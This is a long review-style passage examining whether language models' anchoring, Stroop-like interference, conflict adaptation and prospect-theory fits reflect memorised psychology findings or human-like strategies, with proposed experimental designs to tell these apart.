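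Low and high anchors rely on many of the same connections within a model. The top 5% of connections for each overlapped by 66% to 71%, and those found with one kind of anchor worked almost as well for the other. Instruction training made more difference than the direction of the anchor. The original and instruction-trained models shared about 65% of their top connections, but for low anchors, the instruction-trained Qwen's top 5% scored only 0.29 in the original Qwen, compared with 0.92 for the original's own top 5%. The important connections were in earlier layers in Llama, as Huang and colleagues had found, but in the middle and later layers in Qwen.

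### Confidence matters more than being right

Owusu and colleagues also describe an earlier finding from Owusu and Feldman's *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* (2026) that models can resist anchors when they are confident but wrong, and remain susceptible when their confidence is low, even when they are accurate.

Recall of published results doesn't predict this, since a remembered figure of 45% doesn't depend on the model's confidence in its own answer. The finding does fit a model that treats the anchor as evidence, because higher confidence is a reason to give a hint less weight. But a slot machine's number should get no weight at any level of confidence, so the shifts in Qwen are hard to call sensible.

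Confidence could also protect a model from anchoring for a purely arithmetical reason. Suppose that mentioning a number always doubles the model's odds of choosing it over the correct answer. If the model was split evenly between the two, the anchor's probability rises from 50% to 67%. If the model was 99% sure of the correct answer, the anchor's probability rises from 1% to about 2%. Confidence can therefore reduce the effect of an anchor even if the model doesn't weigh any evidence.

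### How far a pathway counts against recall

The pathways that Owusu and colleagues found are some evidence against recall of published estimates. People's estimates typically fall between the anchor and the answer they would otherwise have given, so a model reproducing those estimates would favour an option in between. Instead, the anchor itself rose relative to the correct answer, which looks more like copying the anchor. The evidence is limited because *m* leaves out the other seven options and, in the instruction-trained Llama, correlated only weakly (0.18) with the overall shift towards high anchors.

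A pathway inside a model shows how a number gets from the prompt to the answer, but not which training text produced the pathway. Numbers often recur within a passage, so ordinary text would train a model to reuse them. Descriptions of anchoring experiments could strengthen the same connections. Even a model imitating the results of those experiments would need a pathway from the anchor to the answer, because its estimate has to move towards that particular number.

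Researchers could narrow this down by locating the pathway in both named and blind prompts. Connections used only in the named prompts might reflect the model acting out the experiment. Researchers could also find the pathway using new questions, block it, and then ask the original question about African countries in the United Nations. If blocking it stopped anchoring on the new questions but not on the original one, something else would have to be producing the effect there, most likely memory of the study.

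## Do Stroop-like effects need any knowledge of the Stroop task?

In an anchoring experiment, the subject should ignore a number. In the Stroop task, the subject should ignore a word. Participants see the names of colours in coloured ink and have to name the ink. A trial is congruent if the word and the ink agree, as when "red" appears in red, and incongruent if they conflict, as when "red" appears in blue. People are slower on incongruent trials and make more mistakes. The usual explanation, which *The role of inhibitory control in garden-path sentence processing* (2024) summarises, is that reading is more automatic than naming colours, so the word's meaning is hard to suppress. The size of the effect is a difference in time:

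congruency effect = average time on incongruent trials − average time on congruent trials

*CogBattery* (2026) compared people with language models on a written version of the Stroop task. People's accuracy fell from 97.6% on congruent trials to 92.5% on incongruent ones, while the models' fell from 92.6% to 55.5%. On incongruent trials, the models gave the word itself as the answer 37.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for people. The gap between models and people was much smaller for models with at least 27 billion parameters.

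### Probabilities instead of reaction times

Unlike a person, who can spend longer on a hard trial, a language model spends about the same amount of computation on each token, however hard the question is. Shaki and colleagues point out that a model's response time depends on the length of the prompt and not on its content. Researchers therefore measure accuracy or the probability the model gives to the correct answer.

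*Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) measured both accuracy and the probability given to the correct answer in the flanker task, where the subject responds to the middle letter of a string such as BBCBB and ignores the others. The models were almost perfect on congruent strings but only 40% to 60% accurate on incongruent ones, compared with 93% to 96% in human studies. Even when a model answered correctly, it gave the correct answer a lower probability on incongruent strings.

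A lower probability differs from a delay because a person who takes an extra tenth of a second and then answers correctly has resolved the conflict, while a model with a lower probability has ended up less certain. The number of words a reasoning model writes before answering might correspond more closely to response time, but it also depends on whether training rewarded long or short answers.

Reaction time is an imperfect measure of conflict even in people, because a cautious person may be slow for other reasons. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, prefer human experiments that fix when participants respond and vary how long they have to process the stimulus. They use a model's number of parameters as a stand-in for processing time. But this compares different models, whereas the human experiments compare the same people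 given more or less time.

### What contamination would predict

Memorizing individual answers would help little in the Stroop task, because the right answer depends on the ink color. Knowledge of the paradigm could matter more, and could either weaken or strengthen the apparent effect. A model that has learned to ignore the word might name the ink color correctly in the textbook task but still make errors when the conflict is less familiar. A model that imitates the human result might give the word to match human errors, or report a delay that never happened if a researcher asked it to play a participant.

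The high error rates are evidence against simple recall of the human results. Published human accuracy is above 90%, so a model that reproduced it would do far better on incongruent trials than the models in *CogBattery* did. It is harder to rule out that the models were acting out the effect, because a model may exaggerate a famous finding, as gpt-oss did with conformity.

### Familiar and unfamiliar conflicts in pictures

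Wang and colleagues tested 47 vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on 4,410 tasks. Some were versions of the Stroop and flanker tasks. Others were new and used images such as a photograph of a tennis racket with the word "skateboard" over it, or a fancy cake labelled "plain". The table shows average accuracy on some of the tasks.

| Task | Congruent | Incongruent |
|---|---|---|
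| Name the ink colour of a word | 96.8% | 93.1% |
| Identify the central letter among others | 87.3% | 86.0% |
| Name an object with a word over it | 97.7% | 81.3% |
| Name an object with text blended into its surface | 86.4% | 85.1% |
| Judge a property, such as style or emotion | 97.1% | 56.2% |
| Use general knowledge against a misleading scene | 95.1% | 69.4% |
| Stroop task with a second conflict added | 59.1% | 36.6% |

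The gap on the ordinary ink-colour task was not statistically significant, while several unfamiliar conflicts produced large gaps. Difficulty may explain this pattern better than prior learning of the textbook task. A face's emotion or a cake's style is less clear-cut than the colour of a word, so a misleading label can influence the answer more easily. Prior learning would also fit the difference between the ink-colour task and those unfamiliar conflicts, but text blended into an object is unfamiliar too, and it produced almost no gap.

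The exact figures call for some caution because the paper also gives an overall congruent average of 85.2% for the tasks with a single conflict, which is lower than the congruent average for each of those tasks.

On the tasks with two conflicts, small models performed at chance on both congruent and incongruent trials. Larger models did better than chance on congruent trials and worse than chance on incongruent ones. Wang and colleagues compare this with people, who guess when they have less than about 200 milliseconds to respond, are then misled by the conflict, and recover after about 400 milliseconds. The below-chance scores are good evidence that the conflicting information drew the larger models towards a particular wrong answer. However, even the largest models didn't fully recover as people do. Larger models also differ from small ones in their training, so model size is an imperfect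 substitute for the time people have to respond.

### A model that cannot act out the experiment

In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed eight models 100 images, one for each pairing of ten colour words with ten ink colours. Ten images were congruent and 90 were incongruent.

Two of the models, CLIP and SigLIP-2, score how well an image matches a sentence instead of writing answers. The researchers compared each image with ten sentences, such as "The text is written in red color", and took the best match as the model's answer. On incongruent images, CLIP matched the correct ink color 20% of the time, but when the sentences were about what the text said, it matched the correct word 97.8% of the time. SigLIP-2 scored 5.6% for ink color and 100% for words.

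CLIP is a useful case because it doesn't follow instructions, so its responses can't be role-play based on knowledge of an experiment. It learned to match pictures with captions, which often repeat the words visible in the pictures. This training would probably be enough to give written words a strong influence on how it matches them.

When Teker and colleagues scrambled the colour words into nonsense, CLIP chose the correct ink colour about 78% of the time. But when they printed the nonsense word "zarp" in the images and added it to the list of possible colours, CLIP chose "zarp" every time. A person naming ink colours would not choose "zarp", but CLIP seems to match visible text with the available answers, even if the text doesn't name a colour.

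CLIP's internal representations fit this account. Teker and colleagues swapped the part of CLIP's image representation associated with one word for the part associated with another. The edited representation always matched the new word better than the old one. The same swap for ink colours worked only 36.7% of the time. The parts for words were also about twice as large as the parts for colours. The method may have missed colour information spread more widely through the representation, so the real imbalance could be smaller.

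### What colour is the question about?

The other six models wrote their answers to the question "What color is the word in this image?" Teker and colleagues made this ambiguous on purpose, since it could refer to the ink or to the colour that the word names. They counted the ink as the correct answer, so a model that reasonably gave the colour named by the word appeared to show interference. *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* (2025) used an even vaguer request, to describe the colour in the image, when the word, the ink and the background all suggested different colours. Human participants in a Stroop task are explicitly told to name the ink. The results from the ambiguous question are therefore weak evidence that models failed to ignore the word, even though LLaVA named only the ink on 54.4% of incongruent images and Kosmos-2 never did.

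Clearer questions gave better evidence, but the results depended heavily on the wording. Alibaba's Qwen2-VL named the ink on 60.0% of incongruent images when the prompt asked for the ink colour of the text. A longer prompt that also told it to ignore the written word reduced this to 31.1%. Across nine wordings, the rate ranged from 24% when the prompt asked for "ink color only" to 97% when it asked for the colour of the letters, though people would probably treat these as the same task.

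### Putting the question in the picture

In *What Color Is the Text?*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) kept the question the same but changed where it appeared. In the standard version, the image contained only a coloured word, and the prompt asked for the colour of the text. In the embedded version, the image also contained the question in black letters, and the prompt told the model to answer the question in the picture. The table shows how often five of the 16 models answered with the written word, on pairs of fairly similar colours.

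| Model | Question in the prompt | Question in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 13.5% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 3.5% | 62.5% |
| Kimi-VL | 1.0% | 67.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.0% | 78.5% |

Some of these models could evidently ignore the word in one format but not in the other. A general rule about Stroop tasks, learned from textbooks, should have helped in both. But moving the question may have changed its meaning. A picture that contains a question and a colour name can look like a question with its answer filled in. "The text" could also refer to the black question, although that reading would lead a model to answer "black" rather than repeat the coloured word.

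Accuracy was very low in both versions because the study used 59 colours with names such as "denim" and "verdigris", and a model that answered "blue" for denim got no credit. When Zhao and colleagues grouped the colours into 11 basic families, accuracy in the embedded version rose from 6.3% to 38.4%, and models still gave the family of the written word 21.6% of the time. With the question in the picture, models gave the written word for an estimated 51.9% (95% confidence interval 35.4% to 66.8%) of the images whose ink colour they had named correctly in the standard version. Inability to name the colours therefore can't explain the errors, although this estimate comes from only five models and few images.

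Hiding a quarter of the word behind solid blocks, which made it harder to read, reduced Gemma 3 12B's rate of these errors from 78.5% to 22.5%. We would expect this drop if reading the word caused the errors.

Zhao and colleagues also tried a prompt that warned three of the models to watch for "Stroop tricks". With this warning, Qwen3-VL 8B gave the word 4.0% of the time, down from 44.5%. Its accuracy rose only from 0.5% to 3.0%, because it mostly gave other wrong colours instead. If the models had been acting out the human result, mentioning Stroop might have made them give the word more often. But the warning also told them to focus on physical appearance, so the mention of Stroop may not have caused the drop. For Gemma 3 4B, a plain instruction to ignore the text reduced the rate from 36.5% to 11.0%, while the warning reduced it to 15.5%.

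Recognizing a possible Stroop trick did not always prevent the error. In one example where part of the word was hidden, a version of Gemini 3 Flash wrote in its reasoning that the image might be a Stroop trick, but still failed to name the ink color.

### Does one conflict prepare a model for the next?

People usually do better on an incongruent trial if the previous trial was incongruent too. Psychologists call this conflict adaptation, and one explanation is that the first conflict makes people apply more control to the second. Hu (2025), in *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, looked for the same pattern by showing 13 models images of two coloured words and asking for both ink colours in order. Hu measured the log probability each model assigned to the correct second colour.

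In 12 of the models, an incongruent second word was easier after an incongruent first word than after a congruent one. The exception, the largest Qwen2.5 model, named every ink colour correctly, so it had little room to improve.

The similarity to people is less close than it sounds, because human trials come one after another, whereas a model receives both words in the same image. The first answer may also clarify the instruction. If the first word is "red" in red ink, the answer "red" fits both reading the word and naming the ink. If it is "red" in blue ink, the answer "blue" fits only naming the ink, so it shows the model which rule to apply to the second word. Hu acknowledges that conflict may help the models understand the task. Researchers could test this by giving a worked incongruent example before every image. If whether the first word was congruent then made no difference, clarification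 would be the better explanation.

Hu also found a group of internal features in InternVL 3.5 4B that were more active when both words were incongruent than when only the second was. Turning them off raised the share of answers that repeated the second word from 17.5% to 59.2% after a congruent first word, and from 2.5% to 20.8% after an incongruent one. Accuracy on congruent second words hardly changed.

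These features evidently help the model name the ink colour, but they may not detect or resolve conflict. If turning them off made the model stop following the instruction and read the words instead, its answers on congruent trials would still be right. The features were also active in many other contexts, and without them the model sometimes answered "ink" instead of a colour.

### Giving familiar words new meanings

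Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, used no colours or pictures. A prompt might state that, in a certain glossary, "doctor" means "forest", then ask for a word related to "doctor". The right answer is "forest", but the ordinary meaning of "doctor" suggests "hospital". The control prompt replaces "doctor" in both places with a word that has few strong associations, such as "class", and keeps the same two possible answers.

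For a prompt *x*, with target *t* ("forest") and distractor *d* ("hospital"), the model's preference for the target is

*S*(*x*) = log P(*t* | *x*) − log P(*d* | *x*)

and the interference score is

Δ = average *S* on the control prompts − *S* on the conflict prompt

A positive Δ means that the familiar word weakened the preference for the target. In one example from a small Gemma 2 model, *S* was 16.78 when the glossary redefined "class" but 8.03 when it redefined "doctor", a difference of 8.75. The model still gave "forest" about 3,000 times the probability of "hospital" in the conflict prompt, so a test of accuracy would have missed the interference. People also usually give the right answer but respond more slowly when there is a conflict, so in this respect the result is closer to the human one than those of most of the picture studies.

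Wang tested 176 redefinitions, each in four kinds of prompt, on 11 open-weight models, counting base and instruction-trained versions separately. The average Δ was positive in every model, ranging from 1.31 to 2.71. It was also positive for every kind of prompt, averaging 3.15 when the new meaning was a rule in a game, 2.06 in a glossary, 1.94 in a definition that applied to one passage, and 1.75 in a technical document.

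Knowledge of the Stroop task is a very poor explanation for these scores. The prompts don't look like the textbook experiment, and nothing written about it would help a model estimate how probable "hospital" should be after someone redefines "doctor". If the old and new meanings compete, interference should grow with the strength of the ordinary association. Wang measured that strength by asking for a related word without giving any new definition. This prediction held for arbitrary redefinitions, words with several meanings and technical terms. It did not clearly hold for antonyms, such as defining "small" as "big", which Wang considers the closest analogue of the Stroop task. Those prompts asked for a synonym rather than a related word, which may have affected the result.

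Some of the interference may be ordinary priming, in which one word makes related words more available. Shaki and colleagues found priming in GPT-3. In one format, its average confidence that a spaced-out string of four letters could form a word rose from 0.56 to 0.76 when a related word came first. Mentioning a doctor could likewise make "hospital" more probable even if the model has no trouble with the new definition. A prompt that mentions a doctor but redefines a different word would show how much of Δ comes from priming.

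Wang then used activation patching in five small models to find out what could undo the interference, replacing activations in the conflict prompt with those from the control prompt at three places: the word being defined, its new meaning, and the word in the later question. Patching all three places restored an average of 92% to 106% of the target's lost advantage over the distractor, depending on the model, while patching the best pair at the same layer restored 59% to 89%.

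The prompts contain different words at two of the three places, so patching those places early in the network nearly undoes the redefinition of "doctor". The third place is more informative because both prompts have the same word there. When Wang replaced that word's activation with one from another item, recovery fell in all 142 tests. The distractor's score still dropped, but the target's dropped much further. Suppressing the old meaning is therefore not enough if the model loses the new one. But the other items usually had different targets, so the patch may have failed only because it inserted information about the wrong word. The experiment also used only antonyms, so it can't explain why stronger associations produced more interference elsewhere.

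### Imitated or reinvented?

In 2023, Shaki and colleagues asked whether GPT-3 imitated human cognitive effects or reinvented them. They tested anchoring, priming, and three effects that psychologists usually measure with reaction times.

In the distance effect, people compare two numbers faster when the numbers differ more. Researchers usually infer from this and related effects that people place numbers on a compressed mental number line (*The Representational Geometry of Number*, 2026). In the SNARC effect, people respond faster to small numbers on the left and large numbers on the right. In the size-congruity effect, people compare the sizes of two things faster when the name of the larger one is in larger print.

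Shaki and colleagues replaced reaction time with confidence, which they calculated by dividing the probability of the correct answer by the total probability of all the allowed answers. GPT-3's confidence was often too high for an effect to show, so they made some tasks harder by putting spaces between letters. They used capital letters in place of large print.

GPT-3's confidence rose with distance when it compared numbers or the sizes of animals, but not when it compared letters of the alphabet. The effect was reversed for months of the year, where neighbouring months were the easiest to put in order. The other two effects were also inconsistent. In the table, "matched" means that small numbers went with "left", or that the larger thing was in capitals.

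| Effect | Task | Mismatched | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNARC | Is the number above or below five? | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| SNARC | Is the number odd or even? | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| SNARC | Odd or even, with an added question about size | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Size congruity | Compare animals | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Size congruity | Compare numbers ("less" or "greater") | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Size congruity | Compare numbers ("smaller" or "larger") | 0.79 | 0.83 |

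Shaki and colleagues thought GPT-3 had probably been trained on papers about these effects, but they found it absurd to suppose that it had turned statements about people's reaction times into differences in its own probabilities. The reversals support their view. A model copying the literature should have done best at sorting numbers into odd and even, since that is a typical way to show the SNARC effect in people, but GPT-3 showed the reverse effect on that task.

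The suggestion that GPT-3 has something like a mental number line is less secure. GPT-3 could also have learned to associate large numbers with "right" or with capital letters from ordinary text that doesn't describe any experiment. In that case, it would be neither imitating the published findings nor using a human-like process it had developed independently. The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the thousands of responses came from a single model and many differed only in details such as punctuation.

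### Habit against instruction

Most of the Stroop-like results need only two influences. Training gives a model habits, such as repeating visible text or continuing with a familiar association, and the prompt gives it an instruction. A simple version of the competition is

log [P(instructed answer) / P(habitual answer)] = *i* − *h*

where *i* is the strength of the instruction and *h* the strength of the habit. If *i* is 3 and *h* is 1, the model favours the instructed answer by about 7 to 1. If *h* rises to 2.5, the odds fall to about 1.6 to 1. Hiding part of a word should lower *h*, and a clearer question should raise *i*. Neither requires the model to have read about the Stroop task. Knowledge of the task may still contribute to the high scores on ordinary ink-naming, by making the instruction easier to follow.

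Psychologists explain the human effect in similar terms. An influential 1990 computer model by Jonathan Cohen, Kevin Dunbar and James McClelland has separate pathways for word reading and colour naming, and extra units that strengthen whichever pathway the task requires. *How the Stroop Effect Arises from Optimal Response Times* (2025) also explains the effect through interacting pathways. Wang and colleagues point out that vision-language models have no units designed for control, and argue that human-like control has emerged from general training.

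The comparison between models and people holds only at a very general level. Almost any system with a strong habit and a weaker competing influence would show a congruency effect, and CLIP shows one even though it doesn't follow instructions. People also keep following the instruction when its wording changes slightly, and they usually resolve the conflict if they have enough time.

Researchers could test both questions more directly by training models themselves. They could train two otherwise identical models, one of them on data with every description of the Stroop task removed. If both showed the same interference, knowledge of the task could not be its cause. They could also vary how much practice a model gets at reading words and at naming colours. If the human account applies, the ink colour should interfere with reading the word in a model that has had far more practice at naming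 colours.

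## What would show that a model shares the human strategy?

A congruency effect or an anchoring index reduces a model's behaviour to one number, which many strategies can produce. Researchers therefore often fit a psychological equation to the whole set of answers. This describes the behaviour in more detail, but even a very good fit may not show which strategy the model used.

### When two strategies share an equation

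Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, asked nine language models to estimate simple quantities, such as the ratio of a short line to a longer one. In one experiment, the estimates of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick drifted towards the middle of the range, as people's usually do. One explanation is that the observer combines the ratio it sees, *x*, with a prior expectation, *m*:

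estimate = *k* × *x* + (1 − *k*) × *m*

Here *k* is larger when the observation is more reliable. A cruder explanation is a fixed habit of shrinking every answer in the same way:

estimate = *w* × *x* + *b*

Suppose the estimates follow 0.8*x* + 0.1. Under the first explanation, the observer gives 80% of the weight to the line and 20% to an expectation of 0.5. Under the second, the observer multiplies by 0.8 and adds 0.1. Both explanations predict the same estimate for every line, so no amount of data from this experiment could distinguish them.

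Ma and colleagues therefore test how models respond when conditions change. If the researcher blurs an image, a Bayesian observer should rely more on its expectation, but a model following a fixed habit should not. They scored each model on five such changes in three tasks. One of the five is weak evidence because its prompt told the model to behave like a Bayesian observer. Blurring gives no such hint, and many models gave a blurred picture of the lines less weight when they also had a text version. A program generated the lines, so the models can't have remembered the answers.

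Accurate models didn't always weight their sources of information sensibly. GPT-5 Mini could estimate distances in a maze almost perfectly from a text description, but when it also had a picture, it gave the picture too much weight, even though it read the picture much less well than the text.

### Recalled answers can look like human parameters

Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choice, gives a gain of *x* the value *x*^α and a loss of *x* the value −λ*x*^α. The parameter λ measures loss aversion. The standard human estimates are 0.88 for α and 2.25 for λ.

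Suppose a language model has read that people usually turn down a coin toss that would win them £20 or lose them £10, and it repeats this answer. With α at 0.88, the gamble is unattractive only if λ, the loss-aversion parameter, is above 1.84. A fit to the model's answer will therefore show strong loss aversion, even though the model did not weigh the possible gain against the possible loss.

A fit can also make a model's behaviour look more human than it is. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, had nine models choose between gambles and sure amounts. Some version of prospect theory fitted best for eight of them. But the loss-aversion parameter λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, so most of the models were barely loss-averse. Five of the nine took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it was worth more on average than the sure amount, and at most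 10% of the time when it was worth less. Prospect theory fitted best because it could also account for small departures from choosing the option with the higher average value, such as a preference for the sure amount when the two options were worth the same.

Some of the fitted values are meaningless. In a second task, about trading shares, GPT-5 nano's choices were so regular that the equation predicted every one. The fitted λ was 1.106, with a confidence interval of 1.101 to 1.115. But the model had declined every gamble whose gain equalled its loss, and any λ slightly above 1 predicts that, so Marks and Vollberg rightly disregard the estimate.

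The contamination controls are partial. A program generated the gambles, so the models could not have recalled individual answers. However, a choice between a gamble and a sure amount is the classic prospect-theory set-up, and the first task's prompt described the models as participants in a decision-making study. The share-trading prompt did not describe them this way, and the only usable estimate of λ from that task was 1.007. Models that were reciting or acting out the textbook result should have shown much more loss aversion in at least the first task.

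### How much weight should an anchor get?

A better test starts from a prediction that the rival explanations don't share. Suppose a subject combines its own knowledge with an anchor and weights each by its reliability. If *s* is the standard deviation of its prior knowledge (how far off its own guess is likely to be) and *t* is the standard deviation of the anchor, then

weight of the anchor = *s*² / (*s*² + *t*²)

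In this example, *t* is 20, the subject's own guess is 100 and the anchor is 150. The table gives the anchor's weight and the resulting estimate.

| How the subject answers | Knows a lot (*s* = 5) | Knows something (*s* = 20) | Knows little (*s* = 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights by reliability | 0.06 (103) | 0.50 (125) | 0.90 (145) |
| Recites a textbook average of 0.5 | 0.50 (125) | 0.50 (125) | 0.50 (125) |
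| Copies the anchor | 1 (150) | 1 (150) | 1 (150) |

A researcher who used only the middle column could not tell weighting from recital. The two outer columns aren't enough either, because a model could follow a cruder rule of giving the answer if it knows it and copying the anchor if it doesn't. Bose found an anchoring index near 0 on known facts and near 1 on invented quantities, which fits both this rule and weighting by reliability.

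The experiment therefore needs to test the model at several levels of knowledge, which are easier to control with new items. The researcher could invent a quantity, such as the average weight of an imaginary fish, and supply some measurements. If single measurements have a standard deviation of 60, the average of *n* of them has a standard deviation of 60/√*n*. One measurement gives an *s* of 60, nine give 20, and 144 give 5. The model can't have read about the fish, and the researcher knows how much information the model has.

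Experiments should also vary the source of the anchor. With nine measurements, raising *t* from 20 to 60 should reduce the anchor's weight from 0.50 to 0.10. A model that merely copies numbers when unsure would not be expected to make this adjustment.

The individual answers matter as well as their average. An average of 125 could mean that the model answers about 125 every time, or that half its answers are 100 and half are 150. The second pattern suggests competition between two answers rather than a weighted combination of them.

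Next, the researcher should fit the rival equations to some of the items and use them to predict answers to the others. This penalises an equation flexible enough to fit almost anything. The model could still be recalling answers if the held-out items are as familiar as the rest, so the held-out items should include new subjects and new combinations of knowledge and reliability.

The fitting method also needs testing. In parameter recovery, the researcher simulates answers with known parameters and checks whether the fit recovers them. In model recovery, the researcher simulates answers from each competing equation and checks whether the method selects the equation that generated them. *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (2026) reports model recovery for five accounts of how people learn sequences. The method identified the study's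 preferred account in 98% of the data sets simulated from it, but one of the rivals in only 68%. If a participant had followed that rival, the method would have selected a different account almost a third of the time.

Finally, people should answer the same questions as the model, because people don't always follow the formula. Numbers from a wheel of fortune influence them, even though the formula gives those numbers no weight. A model that followed the formula perfectly could therefore be less like people than one that made systematic errors.

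*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) carried out part of this design with pictures and text. The researchers measured each model's errors with each source alone, calculated the ideal weights, and then made the two sources disagree slightly. In all six models, the picture's weight rose when it should have. Without an instruction to combine the sources, the slopes for five of the models ranged from 0.21 to 0.71, where 1 means a full adjustment.

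A second experiment tested how models weigh a picture against what they already know about an object's colour. A Bayesian prediction based on each model's prior knowledge failed a calibration check, so the researchers didn't compare the models with an ideal. Anchoring experiments that use real-world facts have the same problem, which is a good reason to supply the knowledge in the prompt.

### Equal scores by different routes

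Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) fitted one equation to both people and language models in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*. Their game has four buttons. One shows red 90% of the time and green otherwise, and the others show red 50% of the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in each round, and then says which one is biased. Each red multiplies the odds that a button is the biased one by 1.8, and each green multiplies them by 0.2.

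An ideal player, who always presses the most probable button available and names the most probable one at the end, wins 67.8% of games. People and the best language models both won about 61%. The table shows how many percentage points each group lost by pressing uninformative buttons and by drawing the wrong conclusion.

| Player | Lost through sampling | Lost through conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 |
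| Models with extended reasoning | 5.1 | 2.9 |

People collected evidence well and interpreted it less well, while the reasoning models did the reverse. This difference would not have been visible from the winning percentage alone.

The fitted equation has parameters for how well the player remembers evidence, how firmly it acts on that evidence, and its habits, such as pressing the same button again. Extended reasoning moved most of these parameters closer to those fitted to human players. This is weaker evidence of a shared strategy than it sounds, because good players generally had nearly perfect memory and acted firmly on the evidence, so two competent players will look similar on these measures even if they reason differently.

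Guiomar and colleagues checked that their method could recover the parameters from simulated games. For every player, the equation also predicted held-out choices better than a baseline, but the baseline used only how often the player chose each button. Comparing the equation with a rival theory of how players reason would have been a harder test.

The contamination controls are strong for this kind of study. The task was new and a program generated every game, so the models had no well-known answers to recall. A model could still have learned the method from a statistics textbook, and samples of the models' written reasoning suggest that they combined the evidence explicitly.

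Centaur, the model trained on human choices, performed near chance in the game, no better than comparable Llama models, and its fitted parameters were far from the human ones. Its training had not given it a human strategy that it could use in this game.

### What can variation in the answers show?

Repeated runs of a model often agree where people would disagree. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, ran OpenAI's GPT-3.5 about 1,000 times on each of fourteen studies from Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated well-known psychology experiments. In six of the studies, the answers varied too little for the planned analysis.

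Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found much the same with sixteen classic questions about judgement and choice. They asked each of four leading models from 2023 and 2024 every question 100 times and classed each answer as rational, human-like or neither. In 52 of the 64 combinations of model and question, all 100 answers fell into the same class.

A model can give nearly the same answer in every run without recalling it from training data. In one of Park and colleagues' studies, GPT-3.5 called itself conservative in 99.6% of runs. When they reversed the order of the options, it called itself liberal in 99.3%, though a stored answer should not have changed with the order.

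A model that gives the same answer on every run could still share the human strategy. A thousand runs of one model are more like a thousand measurements of one person than like measurements of a thousand people, and a person who forgot each attempt might well give the same answer every time.

The researcher also partly controls the variation through a setting called temperature. The probability of each possible token is proportional to *e*^(*z*/*T*), where *z* is the score the model gives the token and *T* is the temperature. If a model favours option A over option B by 9 to 1 at a temperature of 1, it favours A by 81 to 1 at 0.5. In an equation fitted to these choices, the model would appear twice as decisive, although its scores hadn't changed. Marks and Vollberg note that the temperatures of their models may have differed without their knowledge, which makes comparisons of this kind less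 certain.

Low variation can also make an effect look enormous, because the usual measure divides by the spread of the answers:

*d* = difference between the averages / standard deviation

A one-point difference between two groups on a rating scale gives a *d* of 0.67 if the standard deviation is 1.5, but a *d* of 10 if the standard deviation is 0.1. One of the studies tested the less-is-better effect, in which a scarf that is expensive for a scarf can seem a more generous gift than a coat that costs more but is cheap for a coat. The effect size was 0.69 in the original study, 0.78 in Many Labs 2 and 9.25 with GPT-3.5. The model's answers differed in the same direction as people's, but they were far more uniform.

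It is more useful to know which questions a model answers inconsistently than how much its answers vary in total. If the model weighs options as people do, its answers should vary most where people waver, for example when a gamble and a sure amount are about equally attractive. There is no reason to expect this pattern if the model is repeating a single memorised answer.

### Famous findings that failed to replicate

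Some published effects disappear when researchers repeat the study with many more people. If a language model shows one of these effects, a shared human strategy is a poor explanation, because people apparently don't behave that way. The model may be reproducing the published claim.

Eight of Park and colleagues' studies gave usable results, and four of those had failed to replicate in people. The effect sizes below aren't all on the same scale, so only their direction and rough size matter.

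| Original finding | Original | Many Labs 2 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading that nature is orderly makes people keener to pursue goals | 0.49 | −0.02 | 0.06 |
| People prone to disgust are more likely to call a director's encouragement of gay kissing intentional | 0.70 | −0.02 | −0.58 |
| Answers about one's relationship and one's life agree more closely in one question order than the other | 0.48 | −0.07 | 0.06 |
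| A parent with extreme qualities does better when people award custody than when they deny it | 0.35 | −0.13 | 2.11 |

GPT-3.5 clearly showed only the last of the four effects, so it wasn't simply reproducing whatever psychologists had published. Its training data may also have included the Many Labs 2 results, which came out in 2018.

The custody result could come from recall of the original study, or from the wording, since "award" draws attention to a parent's merits and "deny" to their faults. The wording explanation was originally proposed for people, and it could be true of a language model even if it isn't true of most people. Testing the model and a new group of people on new choices with the same structure would help distinguish these possibilities.

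GPT-3.5's failure to show a discredited effect is little evidence that it thinks as people do. It also failed to show two of the four effects that did replicate in people, and for one of them it showed a strong effect in the opposite direction.

Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, gave four other models fourteen Many Labs 2 studies, nine that had replicated in people and five that had not. The models seldom showed the effects that had failed to replicate, but they also missed many of those that had replicated. At the lowest temperature, Llama 3 8B showed only about one in eight of them. Saynova and colleagues also counted a study as a failed replication when a model's answers didn't vary enough to calculate an effect, so a model could be scored as correct on a study that had failed in people just because it gave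 nearly the same answer every time.

The results also depended on temperature. The reported scores imply that GPT-4o showed one of three discredited effects at a temperature of 0.5, but three of four at 1.0. A more convincing test would pair each finding that failed to replicate with an equally famous one that did replicate, and would count the model's failure to show a discredited effect only if it could show the real ones.

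### Do larger models answer more like people?

Human-like errors should become rarer as models improve if they come from limited ability, but might become more common if they come from memory of psychology texts. Bini and colleagues found both trends when they compared newer models with older ones, and large models with smaller versions, on six questions about preferences and ten about beliefs. The table shows the change in percentage points, after allowing for differences between companies.

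| Comparison | Questions | Rational answers | Human-like answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer against older | Preferences | −23 | +27 |
| Newer against older | Beliefs | +41 | −33 |
| Larger against smaller | Preferences | −33 | +22 |
| Larger against smaller | Beliefs | +24 | −16 |

All the changes were statistically significant except the 22-point rise. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback makes models' preferences more human, while more data and computing power improve their beliefs.

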